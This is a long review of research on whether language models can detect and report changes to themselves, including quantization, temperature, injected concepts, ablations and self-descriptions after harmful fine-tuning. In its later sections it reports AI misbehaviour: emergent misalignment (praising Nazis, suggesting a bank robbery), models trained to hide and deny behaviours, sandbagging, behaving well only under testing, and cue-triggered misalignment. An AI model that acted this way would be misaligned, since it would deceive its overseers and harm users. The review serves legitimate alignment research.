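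In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026), an intact 27-billion-parameter model found and repaired a damaged part of a copy of itself, but the researchers had told it about the damage and given it graded answers.

Poon and Xu (2025) reached a more positive conclusion about self-reports in an earlier study, *Building Self-Awareness of LLMs Over Weight Quantization*. They asked models including Qwen, Mistral, LLaMA and GPT-3.5 whether they were compressed, and report that many answered accurately, especially when the prompt included reference examples. Izawa and colleagues object that the examples leaked the correct labels and that the study had no chance-level baseline.

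### Reporting the sampling temperature

Researchers have also asked models about their sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the software picks each token. The software divides the model's scores by this number, so a high temperature gives unlikely tokens a better chance. Unlike quantization, this happens after the model has computed its scores. The temperature therefore affects the activations only through the text already written, and the model has to infer it from that text, as any other reader would.

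Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, tested whether Google's Gemini Pro 1.0 could report its own temperature. When they asked for it directly, the model usually denied having one. They then asked it to write a sentence about elephants and judge from that sentence whether its temperature was high or low. At a low temperature, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals and correctly answered "low". At a high temperature, it wrote about hordes stampeding "for love hidden in quivering scents" and correctly answered "high". They count this as a minimal form of introspection because the temperature affected the sentence, which in turn affected the report.

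Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that a model introspects only if it can learn about its internal state more reliably than an outsider could with the same amount of computation or less. They contrast this with someone who wakes up, sees a thermometer reading taken during the night, and reports a fever. The report may be correct, but anyone could have made it by reading the thermometer.

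They then tested four GPT and Gemini models at temperatures from 0 to 2. The models wrote factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (video game creatures). Whatever the real setting, the models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence. In a second experiment, models judged their own temperature no better than chance, and no better than other models did. These reports weren't accurate enough to be useful as warnings, even to a user who doesn't care whether a warning comes from introspection or from reading the output.

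A longer text can contain enough information to work out the temperature. *Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models* (Mikhaylovskiy, 2026) does this by finding the temperature that makes the text's tokens most likely. Suppose a model repeatedly chooses between tokens A and B, and scores A 2 points higher than B. A should appear 88% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 73% at a temperature of 2. If A appears in 73 of 100 choices, the temperature is probably about 2.

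For most models, this method's estimates were close to the real setting, except at very low and very high temperatures. But it uses the model's exact scores for every token in texts of 200 tokens, whereas Song and colleagues asked models to judge a single sentence and answer in words.

### Comparing with a remembered normal state

Izawa and colleagues propose that a model memorise the pattern of its unquantized activations and report any departure from it, instead of learning a label for each kind of quantization. In the simplest version, a developer would record the activations for a fixed prompt and set an alarm for when later activations differ from that record by more than a threshold. This might detect quantization methods absent from the model's training, because it wouldn't depend on the direction in which the activations shift.

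The researchers haven't tested this idea, and it has obvious difficulties. If the record is stored in the model's weights, quantization will alter it too. A harmless update could also trigger a warning, and the size of a shift may not match how much ability the model has lost. A developer who only wants to know whether the weights have changed can compare the files directly.

Self-detection would be more useful when the developer no longer controls the files. Izawa and colleagues suggest that it could help reveal unauthorised copies, or tampering that uses quantization to get around a model's safeguards. They also warn that it could make tests less reliable. If a developer tests a model at 16 bits and releases it at 4 bits, a model that could tell the difference might behave well only during the tests, or hide a dangerous ability. They find it reassuring that current models don't detect quantization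 without training, but the adapter shows that models can partly learn to detect it. Developers could reduce this risk by testing the quantized version they release.

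## Detecting other internal changes, and training models to describe them

Quantization changes almost every weight slightly, so it is hard to say what a quantized model could have noticed. For a cleaner test, researchers leave the weights alone and change the activations at one known place while the model runs. They then ask the model whether anything happened and compare its answers with those from runs in which they changed nothing.

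### Adding a concept to the activations

The best-known version of this test is concept injection, which Jack Lindsey of Anthropic introduced in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. It works like this:

1. The researcher records the model's activations on a text that expresses a concept, such as a passage in capital letters, and subtracts its activations on an ordinary text. The difference, v, is a direction that represents the concept.
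2. The prompt explains that researchers can inject "thoughts" into the model and that they do so in only some trials.
3. In those trials, the researcher adds the direction at one layer: new activation = old activation + α × v. The number α sets the strength.
4. The model says whether it notices an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.

When Lindsey injected the direction for capital letters into Claude Opus 4.1, the model reported an injected thought related to loudness or shouting. The report came at the start of its reply, so the model can't have inferred it from its own text. At the best layer and strength, Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time. Ferrara reports no false alarms in 100 control trials. If each reply is scored as a yes-or-no report, those two rates give an AUROC of 0.6.

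Other Claude models did less well, and Lindsey describes the ability as highly unreliable. He warns that researchers can check only whether Claude detected an injected thought and named the concept correctly. For example, Claude called one injected thought "overly intense", and it may have made that detail up.

Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to testing for a comparator. He inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", as Claude's reply, and Claude then called it an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the activations from before the reply, Claude accepted the word as intentional. Claude seems to have checked the word against its earlier activations, and the injection misled it much as an intention to move misled the patients with the false hand.

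A check like this could catch a word that someone else put into the reply, but it would be less useful for detecting damage to the model itself. If the damage makes a model compute the wrong answer, the answer it writes will match the one it computed, so there is no mismatch to detect.

### Asking after the injection has stopped

In Lindsey's test, the injection is still active while the model answers, so it might affect the answer directly. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Latent Introspection* by injecting a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed a fixed opening exchange. They then asked the model whether there had been an injection. The earlier injection could still affect the answer because a model stores intermediate results for text it has read and uses them when it processes later text.

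When the researchers simply asked the question, the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. Adding a document that explained how a model could have access to its earlier activations raised these probabilities to 39.9% and 0.8%. The researchers also read off provisional answers at intermediate layers, where the probability of "yes" after an injection came close to 100% before dropping sharply in the last two or three layers. The model evidently computed a signal that mostly did not reach its final answer.

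The model could often pick the injected concept from a list of nine. In the most successful setup, it identified programming 99.9% of the time and death 89% of the time, but it never identified cats or bread. General noise in the activations would not produce correct names.

The wording of the question strongly affected accuracy. Asking vaguely whether some concept seemed "particularly salient" gave 68–84% accuracy, averaged over trials with and without an injection. A prompt that incorrectly said the weights had been fine-tuned worked about as well as one that correctly described the injection, so a "yes" doesn't show that the model knew what had happened to it. In Llama-3.3-70B, the explanatory document had the opposite effect, lowering accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%.

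Two of the control experiments are relevant to damage. In one, random noise as strong as the injected concept produced almost no extra "yes" answers, and rounding errors probably resemble noise more than a concept. In the other, injections changed the model's answers to factual questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 percentage points, so some of the effect may come from the model becoming less certain in general.

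### Eight models and 78,000 measurements

Ferrara ran the largest experiment of this kind, with over 78,000 measurements on eight models of 0.5 to 15 billion weights. In each trial, Ferrara ran a model normally on a question from a standard test, then again with one internal component altered, for example by setting some activations to zero or rescaling them. Ferrara then asked the model whether its computation had changed and how sure it was. Ferrara also asked where the change was, what kind it was, and what it had taken away.

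Besides sham runs, Ferrara used two other controls:

- In damage-matched runs, Ferrara disturbed the activations in a random direction, with the strength set so that the model's next-token probabilities shifted about as much as in the real alteration.
- In observer runs, an unaltered copy of the model answered the questions using only the visible text.

The models' yes-or-no answers had an AUROC of 0.5007. Statistically, any advantage over guessing was below 0.15 percentage points, which is far too small to be useful. This estimate is based on 11,216 pairs of altered and sham runs on just two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. In the comparison of all eight models, which had 508 usable pairs, performance was also at chance overall, but the results for individual models are too noisy to mean much. In further trials on three models, varying the altered component and its depth made no clear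 difference.

Some models scored at chance because they gave nearly the same answer every time. Qwen2.5-7B always reported no change. Mistral-7B reported a change in 94.9% of altered runs and 89.5% of sham runs.

The damage-matched control worked properly for only one model, Qwen2.5-7B. For Mistral-7B, the random disturbance shifted the probabilities about 40% more than the real alteration did. For the other six models, Ferrara matched the size of the disturbance but not its effect.

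GLM-4-9B reported a change in 38% of runs with a random disturbance, compared with 6.7% of runs with the targeted alteration and about 4.5% of sham runs. Most of the other models also reported a change more often after a random disturbance than after the targeted one. Ferrara interprets this as a response to disturbance in general, not as knowledge of what was altered, but a general response is what a warning of damage would need. GLM-4-9B's answers seem to have contained some information about whether it had been disturbed, although the random disturbance may simply have been more damaging than the targeted alteration.

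### Signals that the answer leaves out

Qwen2.5-7B's "no change" answers did not mean that there was nothing to report. Ferrara measured four possible signals in this model:

| Signal | How well it separated altered from sham runs |
|---|---|
| Yes-or-no answer | AUROC 0.500 |
| Stated confidence in that answer | AUROC 0.647 |
| Linear probe on the activations | 95.8% accuracy, where guessing gives 50% |
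| Yes-or-no answer after training to report alterations | AUROC near 1.0 |

The probe reached 75% for Mistral-7B. Probes that Ferrara trained on later layers made no errors on 48 test examples in either model, so the alteration was still detectable close to where the model produces its answer. But like the probes that detected quantization, these learned from labelled examples, which the model doesn't have.

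Training can supply examples of such changes. Ferrara trained a LoRA adapter for Qwen2.5-7B on 400 altered runs and 400 sham runs. The adapted model then correctly classified 100 altered runs and 100 sham runs. The test alterations used new random directions but were of the same type and in the same layer as those in training. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites a similar result for concept injection, in which trained models detected up to 95.5% of injections with no false alarms and named 71.2% of concepts that were not in their training.

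The confidence result is the one exception among the untrained models. Qwen2.5-7B said "no change" in all 94 altered runs and all 96 sham runs that gave a usable answer. Its average confidence in that answer was 0.86 in the sham runs, where it was right, and 0.62 in the altered runs, where it was wrong. The answers alone could not distinguish altered runs from sham runs, but someone who knew the model's normal confidence could have made a slightly better guess.

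Ferrara selected this result as the largest of eight without correcting for the number of comparisons, although the result remained when unusable answers were scored differently. The alteration might also lower the model's stated confidence on any question. Asking the model for its confidence in an unrelated fact during the same runs would help test this.

Ferrara asked models what the change had taken away, which was the question closest to testing whether they notice a lost ability. Ferrara couldn't score the answers because nobody knew what concept or skill the altered components represented. In 967 of 1,184 altered runs, the models also declined to say where the change was, answering that they could not name a layer.

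These results don't directly contradict Lindsey's. Lindsey tested Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, commercial models that outsiders can't alter, and injected meaningful concepts at the strength that worked best. Izawa asked about quantization and Ferrara asked about altered components, both without the advantage of a meaningful concept injected at the most effective strength.

### Something unusual, but where?

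Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that models may detect an anomaly without distinguishing a change in their activations from something unusual in their input. If a test contains only normal and injected trials, "my activations were altered" and "something is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials, so a model that detects only that something is unusual can still get a perfect score.

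They therefore added a "gaslight" condition, which leaves the activations unchanged but uses a prompt telling the model that it is obsessed with a concept and relates everything to it. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern, detecting some injections with very few false alarms. But they also reported injected thoughts in many gaslight trials. When the researchers offered "manipulated text" as a third answer, Llama performed close to chance and chose "altered activations" too often, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

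The third answer let the models name the text as the cause, which largely addresses the objection that a prompt about an obsession also puts a thought into the model in the ordinary sense. Lindsey found stronger counterevidence: Claude models could copy a sentence correctly while also naming a concept he had injected over the same words. This suggests some ability to separate text from injected activations, but researchers outside Anthropic have not been able to run the gaslight test on those models.

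Singh and colleagues also set the stricter requirement that, to introspect, a model must represent something about its own state. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. The rule might be right every time without representing anything about the model's state as such.

That rule would be good enough for a warning of damage. A developer could also rule out the prompt as the source by asking the same questions in the same words before and after a modification, since any consistent difference in the answers must then come from the model. A user has more reason to care about the source, because a strange prompt could set off a false warning. The remedy also depends on the source, since starting a new conversation would remove a misleading prompt but wouldn't repair damaged weights.

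To warn of lost capability, a model must respond to lasting damage, and injection tests provide little evidence that models do. Like the noise in Fornasiere's experiment, an injection leaves other parts of the model or the text undisturbed for comparison. Lasting damage to the weights may not leave anything to compare against. An injection also need not reduce any of the model's abilities. Claude may multiply just as well with a thought about shouting injected into its activations, so noticing the thought doesn't show whether it would notice becoming worse at multiplication.

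### Training a model to describe its fine-tuning

Fine-tuning makes a lasting change, and researchers have trained models to put such changes into words. They first fine-tune many copies of one model, each in a known way. Then they train a single adapter that makes any of these copies describe what it learned. Izawa's adapter for reporting bit-width used the same idea with three fixed labels, whereas these adapters produce free text. Training minimises this loss:

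loss = average over i of −log P(yᵢ | q; M + Δᵢ + A)

Here M is the original model, Δᵢ is the change to copy i, A is the adapter, q is a question such as "What topic were you trained on?", and yᵢ is the correct description. Only A changes during training. As in Izawa's training, the question is the same for every copy, so it contains no information about how a particular copy was changed.

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) call this Diff Interpretation Tuning in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*. They made 4,760 copies, each of which brought up a particular topic only when the prompt contained a secret code. For instance, one copy worked basketball into its answers only when the user's message began with the right digits. They trained the adapter on 4,660 copies and tested it on the other 100, whose topics were new. A second adapter learned to give the headline behind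 a set of news stories that a copy had been trained on.

An AI judge scored the descriptions from 1 to 5. These are the results for Qwen3-4B:

| Adapter | Hidden topics | News headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on hidden topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| Trained on news headlines | 1.22 | 4.22 |
| None | 1.21 | 1.00 |

Each adapter worked well on new examples of the kind of change it had learned but was almost useless on the other kind. The topic adapter also worked with new types of trigger, such as an invisible character in the prompt, and with larger changes to the weights. But when Goel and colleagues trained an adapter to report the secret code itself, it failed in all 100 tests on each of five models. They suggest that a model can produce a hidden behaviour more easily than it can work backwards to the input that triggers it.

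### Wider training and harder tests

*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a much wider range of changes. Its main adapter learned from about 600 modified copies of Llama-3.3-70B, whose habits included mentioning tidal pools in any context and playing down fire risks. A second stage of training favoured accurate descriptions over invented ones.

The adapter was tested on AuditBench, a set of 56 models trained to have hidden behaviours and to deny them. An AI investigator with access to the adapter identified the behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. The investigator had ten guesses per model, so neither figure is the accuracy of a single self-report.

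The adapter also carried over to some changes that were very unlike its training data:

- Nine models had learned to answer harmful requests written in code. One of five guesses based on the adapter's output was right 57.8% of the time, though the adapter never mentioned the code.
- One model had learned 52 habits that exploit flaws in an automatic scoring system. With the adapter it admitted 16 of them, up from 2, but not the aim of getting high scores that connected them.

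The test closest to detecting a lost capability involves sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability. Shenoy and colleagues used an adapter whose training included models that answered maths questions correctly only when given a password. On two new sandbagging models, which ten earlier methods had failed to identify reliably, 33% of the adapter's answers described some form of sandbagging, compared with 15.8% on similar models that weren't sandbagging. Those rates give a d′ of about 0.56, a weak signal, and the answers did not identify the specific behaviour. The sandbagging models still had the abilities they weren't fully using, so the test doesn't show that an adapter could report the loss of an ability.

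The adapters were better at describing changes than at describing the original model. An adapter reported two hidden behaviours in 22% and 26% of answers when later fine-tuning had introduced them, but in only 8% and 10% when they were already in the model the adapter was trained on.

Making hundreds of fine-tuned models is expensive, and an adapter can end up memorising them. Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026), in *WaXup*, create extra training examples by averaging the weights of two existing models:

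merged model = λ × model 1 + (1 − λ) × model 2

The number λ is between 0 and 1. A merged model tends to show both behaviours, so the adapter learns to describe them together. If one model flatters users and the other secretly favours a country, the target description mentions both.

On the AuditBench versions of Qwen3-14B, this raised the share of direct answers that named the hidden behaviour by 4.7 percentage points, or 31%, which implies a rise from roughly 15% to 20%. It also made adapters more reliable on models fine-tuned with different settings, such as another learning rate. The gain was only 0.36 points for the hardest-to-read group of models. Boëlle and colleagues note that merging can only recombine behaviours already in the training set, and that an adapter works only with versions of the original model it was trained for.

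### A separate reader, and the problem of invented changes

An adapter trained only on models that have changed is never trained to say that nothing happened. *Imprint Reader* (Chen, Lin and Shao, 2026) includes empty updates and random noise as controls during training. In both cases, the correct response is to report no specific new knowledge or behaviour.

Their Reader is a full copy of Qwen3-14B, trained to describe weight changes that the researchers temporarily add to it. They trained it on 8,592 changes that each taught a fact and 8,592 that each taught a behaviour. The questions they asked it gave no hint of the change's subject.

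The Reader rarely succeeded on new changes. The researchers drew 100 descriptions of each change and counted a success if at least one was fully correct. Even by that generous measure, the Reader succeeded for 2% of the facts and 16% of the behaviours. Someone who didn't already know the answer would also have to work out which of the 100 descriptions was right.

The Reader's probabilities nevertheless contained some information about the specific change. Each token of the correct description was about 13% more likely, on average, with the matching change attached than with another change of the same kind. Goel's adapter probably did better, with a score of 4.76 out of 5, because it only had to name a topic, while the Reader had to state a complete fact or behaviour without knowing what sort of subject to expect.

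### The describer is also a modification

Nearly all of these methods train models to describe something that training added, such as a topic, a fact or a habit. Training them to report a decline would require different examples. A developer could damage many copies of a model in different ways, measure what each copy lost, and train an adapter to report the loss, with undamaged copies as controls. The developer would need to vary the damage, since Goel's adapters failed on a new kind of change and Izawa's failed on new quantization methods.

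Even a successful adapter wouldn't show that the damaged model had detected anything by itself. The model that gives the description has different weights from the damaged one, and it learned to report from examples a developer chose. Goel and colleagues warn that the adapter could interfere with the change it is supposed to describe, and Izawa's adapter also had side effects.

A developer can limit the side effects by attaching the adapter only during checks. But then the version people use has no adapter and is no more able to report a problem than before.

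## Self-reports after harmful fine-tuning

A developer who suspects that fine-tuning has made a chatbot harmful could ask the chatbot whether it is harmful. This takes far less work than training a reporting adapter, which can require hundreds of modified models. Some harmful models describe themselves as harmful, but others that give equally harmful answers describe themselves as safe.

### Narrow training, broad harm

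Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after a model is fine-tuned on bad data from a narrow domain. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect with wrong advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. After training on wrong car advice, for example, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. A developer who read the training data would find little to suggest this result, so a truthful self-report could reveal something the data doesn't.

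### Describing a learned habit

Another 2025 study by Betley and colleagues gave some reason to expect truthful answers. They fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour without naming it, and the models could then describe it. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated this with three behaviours: preferring gambles to safe payments, writing insecure code, and manipulating someone into saying a chosen word. When asked questions such as whether they write secure or insecure code, the models described themselves correctly in 100% of answers about gambling, 82–85% about code and 56–72% about the word game.

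Adding a single direction to the original model's activations produced nearly the same descriptions. The directions for gambling and insecure code were almost unrelated, and adding the wrong one produced correct descriptions only 10–22% of the time.

A model could pass this test without examining its own behaviour. If the added direction represents risk, for example, it would make the model more likely both to choose a gamble and to produce the word "risk" when asked what it prefers. The description would be correct because the added direction caused both the description and the behaviour.

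### Models made harmful and then repaired

Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, tested whether models' descriptions of themselves track changes in their harmfulness. For each of three sizes of GPT-4.1 (full, mini and nano), they fine-tuned one copy on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions and another on 6,000 pieces of insecure code. They then tried to repair each copy by training it on correct answers or secure code. Including the three originals, this gave them 15 models.

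The researchers measured harmfulness with 320 prompts that invited harmful answers, such as insults, stereotypes and dangerous advice. Each model answered every prompt ten times, an AI judge scored the answers from 1 to 5, and only the most harmful of the ten counted. Each model also assessed its own harmfulness in four ways: choosing a word, giving a number, using an agreement scale, and answering an unrelated question in one of two languages, one standing for "harmless" and the other for "harmful". The researchers converted both measures to a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful).

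Across the 15 models, the rank correlation between harmfulness and self-assessment was 0.79. The originals scored 0.07–0.08 for harmfulness and rated themselves at 0.00–0.06. These are the scores for the other 12:

| Model | Harmfulness after bad training | Self-rating | Harmfulness after repair | Self-rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, full | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Trivia, mini | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
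| Trivia, nano | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| Trivia, average | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Code, full | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Code, mini | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Code, nano | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Code, average | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Models usually give flattering answers to questions about themselves, so self-ratings of about 0.6 for harmfulness are notable whatever their cause. But some individual models made large errors that the averages don't show. The repair reduced the nano trivia model's harmfulness only from 0.73 to 0.60, yet its self-rating fell from 0.63 to 0.17. Of the three models trained on insecure code, mini was the most harmful but rated itself the least harmful. After the repair, it was less harmful but rated itself more harmful than before.

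The correlation of 0.79 depends heavily on the extremes. The three original models are near the bottom on both measures, and the three harmful trivia models are at or near the top. Among the other nine models, the correlation calculated from the published scores is only about 0.2. Removing extreme cases lowers almost any correlation, and nine models are too few for a precise estimate. But the nine include the partly repaired models, which a developer might easily mistake for safe ones.

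The harmfulness score counts only the worst of ten answers, which may explain part of its gap with self-assessment. A model that gives harmful answers 10% of the time has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of giving at least one in ten attempts. It would get a high harmfulness score even though "harmless" correctly describes most of its answers. The two scales also aren't equivalent, so a harmfulness of 0.43 and a self-rating of 0.14 don't prove that a model underestimates its harmfulness by 0.29. Changes in the two scores are more informative. In the nano trivia model, the self-rating fell more than three times as far as harmfulness did.

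A simpler explanation is also possible for the trivia models, which were trained to answer questions wrongly. The original models answer that they are harmless, so a model that has learned to give wrong answers might answer that it is harmful. The repair taught the models to answer correctly again, which could bring back "harmless" even if they still gave harmful answers to open-ended prompts. The mini and nano models' results fit this pattern. Vaugrante and colleagues acknowledge that the self-ratings may partly reflect learned behaviour rather than introspection. The trivia models also rated themselves as most harmful when choosing between words and least harmful when giving a number.

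### Harmful models that identify as safe

Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, found models whose self-reports were badly wrong. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B separately on six kinds of bad data and tested each version on 350 questions that invited harmful answers. They also showed each version descriptions of two AI systems and asked which it resembled more. For example, one system challenged harmful stereotypes, while the other considered gender equality unnecessary. The researchers repeated some of the tests with Llama-3.1-70B:

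| Training data | Qwen: questions with a harmful answer in ten attempts | Qwen: chose the harmful system | Llama: chose the harmful system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 87–93% | 96–100% | 95% |
| Extreme sports advice | 87–93% | 96–100% | 81% |
| Bad medical advice | 87–93% | 96–100% | 76% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% | 1% |
| Bad security advice | 97% | 0% | 10% |
| Bad legal advice | 92% | 0% | 14% |

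The models trained on security and legal advice were about as harmful as those trained on medical advice, but Qwen never identified with the harmful system after training on security or legal advice. The researchers don't know which property of the data causes the difference. The result also depends on the model, since the full GPT-4.1 rated itself at 0.59 after training on insecure code.

The three Qwen models that always chose the safe system did shift on a graded scale, where they rated their own misalignment at 0.28 to 0.41, compared with 0.04 for the original. A choice between two descriptions hides a shift like this if the model still leans towards the safe one. A developer who knew the original's rating could see that something had changed, but one who didn't might find a rating of 0.28 reassuring.

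The researchers also showed each model one of its own answers next to an alternative and asked which it would be more likely to write. The Qwen model trained on financial advice chose its own answer 99% of the time when that answer was clearly harmful. The one trained on insecure code chose its own answer only 14% of the time when it was clearly harmful, but 97% of the time when it was harmless.

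This test doesn't show that any of the models recognised their own writing. Each model chose between its own answer and an alternative, and one of the two was always harmful and the other harmless. A model could therefore get these results by always choosing the harmful answer, or always the harmless one. A test of recognition would need both answers to be about equally harmful.

### Self-knowledge or staying in character

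Models may report accurately on themselves because they have some access to their own tendencies, or because they answer in character. Sam Marks, Jack Lindsey and Christopher Olah set out the second idea in 2026 as the persona selection model. On this account, a model learns to imitate many characters from human text, and later training makes one of them, the helpful assistant, the default. Fine-tuning on bad advice is evidence that the assistant is malicious, so the model becomes more likely to write what a malicious character would. If someone asks whether it is harmful, it can answer yes because such a character would, without checking anything about itself.

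There is good evidence that something like a character affects the harmful behaviour. Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o before and after harmful fine-tuning using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's activations into features. One feature, which they call the "toxic persona", had an especially strong effect on harmful behaviour. Strengthening it made the original model harmful, and weakening it made the harmful models safer. When they used reinforcement learning to reward wrong answers, the models' reasoning sometimes mentioned a persona such as "bad boy" or "AntiGPT".

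Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four models with public weights. Strengthening a single feature made up to 62% of answers harmful. The researchers searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

Neither explanation easily accounts for the models that gave harmful legal advice and identified as safe. If models have access to their tendencies, that access must have failed in these cases. The character explanation fits too many results, because fiction has many villains who admit to being evil and many who claim to be good. Weckauff and colleagues suggest that some training data strengthens the traits behind harmful behaviour without much affecting those behind self-description.

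Predicting individual answers is a better test of self-knowledge, because a general impression of being malicious doesn't reveal which answers will be harmful. Weckauff and colleagues asked each model to predict, before answering a question, how harmful a judge would rate its answer on a scale of 1 to 5. All six models predicted too much harm for answers that turned out harmless and too little for those that turned out harmful. Models that described themselves as harmful showed the same pattern as the others, and showing models their finished answers improved the ratings only modestly. A model that always guessed 3 would make the same kind of error, so the results are little evidence of detailed self-knowledge.

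In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that harmful fine-tuning disrupts the assistant's character instead of replacing it with a coherent villainous one. They asked each model "Who are you?" 100 times. Most of the harmful models gave many different answers and often failed to name themselves or their developer correctly. Training models on random labels for whether they had written a text made the harmful behaviour worse, which suggests that confusion about identity partly causes it.

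GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code was an exception. It identified itself correctly in ordinary conversation, but not when the researchers told it to answer as a Python string (text in program code). A harmful model can therefore still give normal answers about who it is.

A developer who only wants a warning could find an answer given in character as useful as real self-knowledge, as long as the same character controls both what the model does and what it says about itself. The models trained on legal and security advice show that developers can't assume it does.

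### What the activation directions show

Weckauff and colleagues also looked for a link between harmful behaviour and self-assessment in the models' activations. For each model, they subtracted its average activations on harmless answers from those on harmful answers to get a harm direction. They got a self-assessment direction in the same way, from answers in which the model rated itself as misaligned and answers in which it rated itself as aligned. They compared the two directions using the cosine of the angle between them:

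cosine = (a · b) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

The cosine between the two directions was close to 0 in all six models, where 1 means that the directions are the same and 0 means that they are at right angles. Linear probes trained to detect either harmful answers or negative self-assessments didn't reliably detect the other. The researchers conclude that models encode harmful behaviour and self-assessment separately, which would allow one to change without the other.

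This doesn't explain why some models misreport themselves, because the directions were also nearly at right angles in the models that correctly identified as harmful. A cosine near zero is also common, since two random directions in a space with 5,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.01 or -0.01. The result still counts against the simplest version of self-knowledge, in which a model rates itself using the same activation pattern that distinguishes its harmful answers.

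This result doesn't rule out a less direct link. A later layer could use information about harmful tendencies to produce a self-rating with its own direction. The self-assessment direction may also partly reflect the words and numbers in the answers, since the researchers averaged activations over each answer's text. A better test would be to strengthen the harm direction while a model rates itself and see whether the rating changes.

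### Training that changes the self-rating

Further training can change how a model rates itself without making the model noticeably more or less harmful. Weckauff and colleagues trained Qwen on one of three sets of 600 examples, either before or after training it on the bad financial, medical or sports advice. In the first set, an AI assistant claims to be conscious. In the second, it claims to be self-aware and able to reflect on its behaviour, and in the third, it denies being conscious.

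Models trained on the consciousness claims before the bad advice rated themselves as more misaligned than models trained only on the bad advice, but were about equally harmful. Training on the claims after the bad advice reduced both harmfulness and self-rated misalignment. Training on denials of consciousness afterwards reduced harmfulness by a similar amount, so claiming consciousness was not necessary for this improvement. The self-awareness examples did not have the same effect, so extra training alone doesn't explain the improvement. Both the claims and the denials present the model as an AI assistant, which may have strengthened its original character.

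Training a model on self-descriptions can also change its behaviour. Tagade and colleagues fine-tuned the original GPT-4.1 on a harmful version's answers to questions about itself. It became slightly more harmful overall than the model that had written the answers. Answers from an unmodified GPT-4.1 had no similar effect. A developer who reused a model's self-reports as training data could therefore spread the harmful behaviour those reports were meant to reveal.

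### Harm that appears only with a cue

A repaired model may be safe in ordinary conversation but harmful in situations that resemble its bad training. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversation. It gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate rose to 22.3% when they told it to write its answers as Python strings. A model trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless examples also remained misaligned when prompts contained similar cues.

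In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. After this training, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers when told that the user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

If someone asks such a model in an ordinary conversation whether it is harmful, "no" may accurately describe how it behaves in that conversation. A developer who knew the cue could include it in the question, but most of the danger comes from cues nobody has thought of.

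Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tested whether models report this kind of behaviour without help. They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B in several ways, including on poisoned fish recipes and on confident lies in answer to trivia questions. Both of these models developed broader harmful or dishonest behaviour that appeared only with certain prompts. Neither model described this behaviour correctly in any of its answers to 100 general questions about how it behaves, each asked five times.

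### Training models to admit misbehaviour

Developers can also train models to be more honest about what they have done. In 2025, OpenAI researchers described a method that trains a model to report its misbehaviour in a separate "confession". In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) tested whether training a model to admit small mistakes also leads it to admit more serious secrets. They trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations in which it answered a factual question, wrongly half the time, and then truthfully said whether its answer was correct.

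The researchers then gave the model tasks with a secret objective, such as sharing a user's location with an outside email address, and told it not to reveal the objective. Afterwards they asked whether it had one. They scored the answers with F1, which is 1 only if the model admits every secret objective and never reports one that doesn't exist. The trained model scored 0.98. The original model scored 0 because it always denied having a secret objective. When asked follow-up questions, the trained model revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task.

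In these tests, the secret objective was written in the model's prompt, so the model could still read it while answering. A model made harmful by fine-tuning has no such text to read. Li and colleagues note that it might pursue an objective without being able to put it into words. The trained model also reported the objective whether or not it had achieved it, so it was describing its instructions more than its behaviour. Questions about harm were the least effective, perhaps because earlier safety training makes models reluctant to call themselves harmful.

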